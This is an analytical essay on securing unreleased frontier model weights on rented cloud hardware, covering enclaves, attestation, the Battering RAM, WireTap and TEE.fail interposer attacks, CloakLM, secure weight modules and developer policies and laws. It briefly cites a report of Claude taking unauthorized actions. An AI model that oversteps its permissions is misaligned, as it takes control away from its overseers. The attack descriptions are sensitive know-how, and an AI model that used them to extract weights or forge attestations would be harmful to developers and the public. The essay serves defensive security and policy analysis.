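Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with an enclave, a cloud provider runs the chip, a chip maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The developer can therefore trust the host's administrators less, but has to trust the chip maker. If someone steals the chip maker's signing keys, or tampers with its products on the way to the data centre, the developer can no longer rely on an attestation.

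The developer also has to trust the loader. A hash shows that the machine is running the approved version, but that version may have a bug that leaks the weights. The design therefore uses a small loader with few outside components. The developer and the host can both compile it from the same source code and check that the files match, so neither can secretly add a feature. If someone finds a flaw later, the developer has to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise a thief could start the old version, get the key and exploit the flaw.

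Engineers staging a new model want to see why it crashes, but enclaves are designed to stop them from looking inside. Many enclaves have a debug mode that lifts this restriction, and engineers may be tempted to use it with the real weights. If the key service releases the real key to an enclave in debug mode, the weights are no longer protected. Engineers could find most faults using dummy weights of the same size, then load the real ones with debugging off.

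Anthropic's own plan requires more trust in the host than the reference design does. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the company's post accompanying the 2025 paper, describes a small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine. Most of the software that serves Claude runs outside the loader and can change often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them.

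However, this loader's isolation depends on the hypervisor, the host's software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. Anthropic wrote that the features needed to share encrypted memory with AI chips were not well established, so for now it would rely on hosts to secure both the hypervisor and the building. The plan would help against a hacker who takes over Anthropic's serving software, but would do little against a theft backed by the host's leadership, the case Habryka worried about.

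### What the chips offer, and how much they slow down

Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data centre chips since the H100. It encrypts the link between the main processor and the AI chips, and the fast NVLink connections between the AI chips, but not the chips' own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that this memory holds readable weights behind access controls, because decrypting them on every use would be too slow. The memory sits in the same package as the AI processor, so it is much harder to tap than an ordinary memory stick.

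Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Nvidia says the systems are moving into full production and that manufacturers are shipping them. A two-terabyte model fits easily in one rack. But training can take thousands of chips across many racks, and Nvidia's encryption doesn't cover the network between racks.

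Published slowdowns vary widely, mostly because of differences in software and workload.

| Source | Conditions | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) | Nvidia H100, a 32-billion-parameter model, inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Just under 1% more delay |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200 with Intel processors, carefully configured | 1–3% less output |
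| The same study | The same hardware with standard software settings | 30–40% less output |
| Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* | Nvidia's own claim | 2% less performance at best |
| Earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues | Various enclaves | 10–20% more delay |

Asad and Grunseid's comparison is the most useful because they ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests an interest in reporting a low figure for the slowdown, but they also published the high one. They found two sources of slowdown. Each operation involving the main processor takes slightly longer, which matters less when the chips handle many requests at once. Encrypting the traffic between AI chips adds a further delay, which grows with the amount of traffic.

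A preview may therefore lose a larger share of its output than a public service, because it has fewer users and handles fewer requests together. But it also needs far fewer machines. If a preview normally needs 100 chips, a 3% loss of output means renting about three more, and a 40% loss means renting about 67 more. Renting 67 more chips might be acceptable for a few weeks, but a 40% loss would be prohibitive for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

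Nvidia's figures don't apply to the other chips that run Claude. Since November 2025, Google has used its TPUs with enclaves in Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models and is meant to hide users' data even from Google. Gekker and colleagues count Amazon's Nitro system and its Trainium AI chips among the hardware that confidential computing projects can use today. Measurements of the slowdown on Google's or Amazon's chips that are as careful as those for the B200 are hard to find.

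With TPUs and Trainium, a developer that distrusts its host must also rely on that host to vouch for the hardware, because Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium and Nitro. To forge an attestation from an Nvidia chip and an Intel processor, a host would need those companies' help or a flaw in their products. An outside review of the design, like NCC Group's review of Nitro, helps, but the host still signs the attestations.

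### Who uses it to protect weights

Most services announced so far are meant to protect customers' data. For example, Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that keeps prompts and answers hidden from the company operating the machines. Apple and Google promise phone users similar protection. These systems can protect weights too, but only if someone encrypts the weights and keeps the key away from the host.

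The clearest example of a developer protecting its weights is Google, which began offering Gemini on machines in customers' own buildings in 2025. These machines use Nvidia's confidential computing to protect both the customer's prompts and Google's model. Google had a strong reason to protect the model, since the customer would otherwise have had a readable copy of Gemini in its own data centre.

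Anthropic and OpenAI are less far along, at least in public. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues reported that OpenAI was working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to their commercial services. Google planned in October to add it to the preview of GPT-6 Astra on its cloud. Nvidia advertises a version called Confidential Bare Metal to "frontier model builders". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that it already protects its best models' weights this way on another company's cloud.

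That may change soon. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forecast on LessWrong, gives a roughly 70% chance that both companies will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It argues that the same system could also protect the weights, because a thief would have to break the protection around users' prompts to reach the weights. If so, demand for privacy might fund security that developers have been slow to pay for on its own.

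### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. Intel offers SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. In all three attacks, the researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
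|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP: the attacker could get into protected memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | SGX: the attacker could steal the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik LLC | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, and secrets inside SEV-SNP |

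Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two devices at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The equipment is within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur attacker. An amateur would still need physical access to the server, and for TEE.fail the researchers also had to modify the server's operating system.

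The attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte, which is roughly the size of a frontier model.

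Stolen attestation keys are a more serious threat to weights than reading memory directly, because the attacker doesn't have to piece the model together from memory traffic. With a stolen key, they can sign a false report that an unprotected machine is a genuine, fully updated enclave. The signature is valid, so the key service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Chuang and colleagues ran work on Nvidia chips with no protection and still passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. Their targets were mainly blockchain systems, along with two applications built on a toolkit called dstack, one of which was a front end for a language model. They did not steal a frontier model, but the result should still worry a developer, because a service that releases decryption keys would rely on the same kind of evidence.

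### What has changed since the attacks

Intel and AMD answered that their enclaves were never meant to withstand attackers with physical access. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and pointed to an integrity mode on some newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD said it planned no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

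This answer is consistent with the companies' earlier technical papers, but less consistent with others' marketing of confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself. The Hacker News (2025) noted that Battering RAM affects public cloud customers who use enclaves for that protection.

The researchers behind Battering RAM confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw it exploits, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used software alone to extract a root secret behind the attestations of an older generation of AMD server chips.

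The main change since 2025 is that customers can check who manages a machine. Intel now supplies a tool that lets a machine's owner sign a certificate for each processor, based on the processor's unique number. AMD gives registered cloud companies signing keys that have a similar effect. Sakurai proposes a version that works across Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds only about five milliseconds to an Intel attestation. With any of these, a key service can refuse a tampered-with server that has a genuine processor but isn't managed by an approved operator.

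### When the host is the suspect

These checks work well against an outsider who owns a server but badly against a thief who works for the host, because they confirm that the machine is in the one place where that thief can open it. For example, Google's certificate on a Google server doesn't reassure a developer worried about theft by someone at Google. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

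A developer could better protect an unreleased model by limiting the decryption key to specific machines. If the key service accepts any updated Intel server, a thief can get the key by breaking any one such server in the world. If the preview runs on 20 servers, the developer can list those 20 processors and reject all others, so the thief has to reach one of the 20. A popular public model would need a list of thousands of processors that changed every day.

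The developer could also inspect the 20 servers before approving them, seal them and install its own cameras. Fitting an interposer normally means switching the server off, so the developer could withdraw approval from any server that goes offline unexpectedly until someone has looked inside. The host would have to agree to this, and its technicians would lose time whenever a part failed. These demands are reasonable for one or two racks but would be a lot to ask for a whole data centre.

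Even without such measures, confidential computing is worth having because an engineer who could otherwise copy the weights remotely would need to exploit a software flaw or have someone physically tamper with the machine. That should stop most of the people Habryka and Karnofsky argued about, though not a team with an executive's backing.

### Scrambling the layout of the weights

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, which leaves the weights readable but makes a stolen copy hard to put in order. The software that runs a model normally stores each layer in one continuous stretch of the chip's memory and places the layers in a predictable order, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong where.

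CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pieces. The legitimate software keeps a map of the pieces, so it can still use the model normally. CloakLM also fills the connection between the main processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The researchers tested the scattering by copying a chip's memory and trying to reorder its contents into a working model. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when it was used. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

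They also simulated a device that listens to the connection while a model loads. The device could copy a small image classifier perfectly without the shuffling, but with it the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

Once the model is running, CloakLM causes no measurable delay unless the operator reshuffles the memory very often. It adds about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading, or roughly 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model over a single connection, but in practice the weights would go to many chips in parallel. The tests used Nvidia L40S chips and models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models.

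CloakLM is designed to protect against attackers outside the machine's own software, such as someone on another customer's machine or someone physically connected to the hardware. It doesn't protect against anyone who controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware, who could read the map. The host of a rented machine usually controls at least the hypervisor, so CloakLM might stop a technician with a listening device but wouldn't stop an engineer with high-level access.

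The protection also depends on the thief's method. A thief who tried every order of the 500,000 pieces in a one-terabyte model would never finish, but a cleverer one might match pieces by their statistical patterns, much as people solve jigsaw puzzles by colour. The thief would have all the pieces and could work on them for months, using better AI models as they appear. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, and they expect attackers to adapt. CloakLM adds little overhead, so a developer could sensibly use it alongside confidential computing, but it would be a poor replacement for it.

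### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a more thorough solution, a secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would accept prompts and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights.

The idea comes from hardware security modules, which banks and others use to hold encryption keys. A bank's computer can use the module to sign data but can't read the key. A weight module would work the same way but be far harder to build, because it would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip instead of a simple encryption circuit.

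Today's enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A weight module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Its memory would have one area for weights, which the developer could write only once, and another for prompts and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two areas without letting any weights cross over, and a separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. The device would erase its secrets if it detected someone trying to open the case. A chip this simple might also be small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its main protections work, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

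Unlike current enclaves, such a module would be designed to withstand a hostile host, including one working with a government. The agenda suggests a target of losing less than 10% of performance. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years just for a casing that could resist the most capable states, and projects several years for the complete module. By then, developers might be building models that the module's fixed circuits couldn't run.

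Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the original model's answers. The agenda proposes limiting how much detail each answer reveals and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but it treats the problem as unsolved.

The proposed module can run a model but not train one, which is a further difficulty for unreleased models. The developer would have to train the model on ordinary chips, where the weights are readable, and then destroy every other copy once the module was loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend destroying other copies under their own design, unless the developer trains the model inside enclaves too. Developers have good reasons to keep those copies, because they keep training a model until shortly before launch and often start the next version from it.

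## What companies promise and what the law requires

No US law requires a developer to limit outgoing traffic or to encrypt weights while a model runs. The developer decides whether to do either, usually by following its own safety policy. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have such policies and to report some kinds of failure. New York will do the same from January 2027.

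### Three developers' policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise stronger protection for more dangerous models. Their policies are much less clear about models hosted on other companies' machines.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers? | Most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that target it or insiders with access to weights | No list in its 2025 framework | Those in RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 depending on the model |
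| Unreleased models? | Yes | Yes, from a set level of capability | Yes, from a set level of capability |
| Outside hosts? | Not in its main policy, but its 2025 safeguards report requires equivalent controls | No known promise specific to hosts | No known promise; Google mostly runs Gemini itself |
| Who checks? | Anthropic, with outside review in narrow cases | An internal group, executives and a board committee | Internal councils |

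OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. That rule became relevant in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the upcoming Astra model might have reached Critical for hacking, and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

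AI Lab Watch's 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, asked OpenAI to explain which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not. According to the review, a model that reaches the "High" level also needs security controls, but the level describes what the model can do, so outsiders can't tell from it who could steal the model.

OpenAI has also promised to give "recommended security controls" to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests, which is weaker than requiring those controls as a condition of access. The Mythos Preview leak in April reportedly began with a contractor that tested models for Anthropic.

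The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is clearer about attackers because it uses RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But these are recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind argues that one developer's security does much less good if the others don't match it.

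### What Anthropic turned into goals

Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table gives the security parts of version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
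|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, with precautions against opportunistic thieves |
| Replace the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at SL4 |
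| Automate AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the last two rows, Anthropic promises less than it thinks the danger requires. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, explains that SL4 used to be part of Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic also dropped an implied commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

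Anthropic's old promises were less firm than they looked, because a footnote let the company relax its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections when it rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to prefer honesty about what Anthropic would do over promises it might not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

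Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses to build strong security falls behind less careful ones, leaving the world no safer. This argument is reasonable for models that several companies can match. If thieves can steal an equally good model from a competitor with weaker security, guarding Anthropic's copy achieves little.

This argument is weaker for an unreleased model that is ahead of everyone else's, because a thief who fails to steal it can't steal an equally capable one from another company.

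If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. But "highly capable" means past the automated research threshold, so a lead in hacking alone, such as the one Mythos Preview seemed to have in April, would not count.

Some of Anthropic's security plans are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched them, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching research projects is far easier than keeping out a spy agency, so meeting that goal is little evidence that the model weights are safer.

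### What the Risk Reports cover

Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards each report describes or to track and report notable changes. The ten security controls in its February and August reports are therefore the closest thing to a current public promise about how it protects weights. That promise is hard to test because of the caveats Anthropic redacted in August.

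The reports must cover every public model, but only some unreleased ones. An unreleased model qualifies if Anthropic uses it internally and decides it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from the model's own misbehaviour or from automated research. A new model with unusual skill in biology could be on a host's machines for weeks without qualifying. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis when it released the model, but the riskiest copying between sites would be over by then.

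The policy does not mention cloud hosts, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. This review could be a useful check if the officer asks what a host's staff can access. Anthropic doesn't publish these contracts.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams in 2026. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, and product teams stopped developing new features.

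Delaying products is expensive, so Anthropic's decision to do so is good evidence that it takes security seriously. It is weaker evidence that unreleased models are secure on Amazon's or Google's machines, because Anthropic's engineers can't repair those companies' systems.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The law applies to anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties apply to developers who, together with their affiliated companies, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

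These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties" (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law). The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing modest protections and carrying them out.

The law has more force against a developer that makes ambitious promises and falls short of them. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. In 2025, Habryka argued on a forum that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy. A similar complaint today might interest the state's attorney general.

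Whether breaking a security promise would violate the law depends partly on which document contains the promise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the same purpose in 2026, and it includes a chapter on security. A promise that appears only in a developer's better-known safety policy may not be part of the framework that the law requires the developer to follow. The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

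SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries.

A developer must publish a report on a new model before deploying it. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so the developer can do this before publishing a report. Giving customers a preview to use in their own work, as in Project Glasswing, is presumably deployment.

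New York's RAISE Act is similar but won't apply until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents sooner than California does. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and would be negligible for Google, so embarrassment is probably the bigger deterrent.

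### The European code

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary code, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more specific than the US laws about unreleased weights. Its measures include:

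- a secure register of every device and location that stores a copy
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- data centres that admit only the staff they need, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices
- background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights

When a developer rents machines, the host has to carry out several of these measures. The developer remains responsible for them, so it has to write them into its contract with the host. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The obligation lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it also covers old backups.

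Developers that sign the code must also state which attackers their security should stop. The minimum includes outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, almost exactly the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. It also includes insiders, whom the code defines by their access to sensitive resources. Its examples are senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies inside the company, and the models themselves.

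An engineer at the host who has access to the weights seems to fit that definition. Anthropic excludes such insiders from ASL-3, which is hard to reconcile with the code unless Anthropic has set a broader goal in its separate legal framework.

### Whether a host has duties of its own

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Whoever trained the model |
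| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Whoever trained the model |
| EU AI Act and its code | In force since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | The company that provides the model on the EU market |

None of these rules clearly gives a company a duty just because it stores or runs somebody else's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models, so they may have duties as developers. But California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report only incidents involving its own models. If Amazon discovered a theft of Claude's weights, it would not have to tell the state under that law. It could still report the theft voluntarily, because the state must accept reports from any member of the public.

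New York's law sets a daily penalty for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. The penalty probably applies only to large developers, since only they have to file the statement, though the wording could be read to cover a host. The law also lets a developer argue that someone else, such as its host, was responsible for the harm, but the host would still have had no duty to report.

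More general laws may apply to a host. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud companies and requires them to send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The host's contract with the developer may be stricter.

Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. A bill would change cloud hosts' legal obligations only if it covered companies that store or run models, as well as those that train them.

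### Two test cases

Suppose a tester sells a login to an unreleased model, and strangers use the model for a week without hurting anyone. In a separate case, an engineer at a cloud host copies the model's weights onto a portable drive, and again nobody gets hurt.

| Rule | The resold login | The copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report due | No report due |
| New York, from 2027 | No report due | No report due |
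| EU code | Probably no report due | The developer must report to the AI Office within five days |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Probably no report due | The host may owe an early warning within 24 hours |

California's SB 53 treats theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", regardless of the weights' commercial value. If a thief kept a working copy of even a very dangerous model for months without causing death or injury, the developer would not have to tell the state.

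If the stolen copy later contributed to someone's death, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states also have a 24-hour rule for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger to life. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't clearly qualify as a critical safety incident, even if the developer expects the thief to use the model soon.

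The injury condition suits laws that focus on catastrophes and spares officials many minor reports, but it works badly for stolen weights. A warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt, when officials could help trace the thief or alert likely victims. New York's new AI office can consider extra reporting requirements, so it may be able to fix this without a new law.

The resold login is even further from being reportable in the United States, because the buyers can use the model but have no access to its weights. It would become reportable if, for instance, they used the model to build a biological weapon that killed more than 50 people. Based on what is public, SB 53 would not have required a report about the outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April either.

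Under the European code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if they only reasonably suspect one and nobody has been injured. The code's examples include unauthorised access to weights or their transfer out of secure storage. Because the code requires a report when a model's "involvement" has led to a breach, a developer could argue that it doesn't cover cases where the model is only the thing stolen. But the code explicitly includes theft by an unauthorised person, so a developer would be unwise to rely on that argument.

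The resold login probably doesn't meet this test unless the buyers use the model to attack someone. The deadline would then be five days, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

The five days start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If the host investigates its engineer quietly for three weeks before telling the developer, the AI Office might not hear of the theft until day 26. A developer can shorten that delay by requiring the host to report any suspected access to weights within hours. Developers don't publish these contract terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the big hosts have accepted them.

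### Public detail, secrecy and outside audits

One argument for publishing more is that outsiders could then test a company's promises, which they could not do in the 2025 dispute over ASL-3. AI Lab Watch suggested that OpenAI publish statements of the form "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed". Such a claim could still be wrong, but it is specific enough for outsiders to challenge.

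The case for secrecy is that some details would help a thief. A thief who knew the exact limit on outgoing traffic could copy weights just slowly enough to stay below it, and one who knew which of Anthropic's controls had serious caveats would start with those. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact details to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

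Many of the facts that outsiders most want to know would hardly help an attacker. A developer could reveal whether it counts host staff as insiders, which attackers its hosts should withstand, and whether an independent team has tried to copy weights from a real server. Spies already assume that bribing an employee might work. But developers have good reason to keep traffic limits, alarm settings and the locations of unreleased models secret.

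A confidential audit can cover information a company keeps secret, because the auditor sees everything but publishes only a conclusion, without the supporting details. Anthropic's policy describes a similar arrangement, in which an outside reviewer receives a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publishes an opinion on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

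However, Anthropic has to commission this review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, asks for one. Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy does not require experience in computer security. A separate yearly review by an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", though they accept that few organisations are ready to do the job instead.

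The AI Office has one advantage, because developers that sign the code must send it a report describing their security measures for each model in full, normally without redactions. But the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. The code also calls for independent security reviews, but only if a developer's own expertise is inadequate, which few developers are likely to admit.

An audit for an unreleased model would have to happen before staging and include the host's sites. Suppose a developer puts copies at 20 sites, two of which have faulty controls, and an auditor inspects five chosen at random. The chance of missing both faulty sites is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55%. Inspecting ten sites would cut it to about 24%. If the developer kept the model at only four sites until just before launch, the auditor could inspect them all, provided the hosts allowed it.
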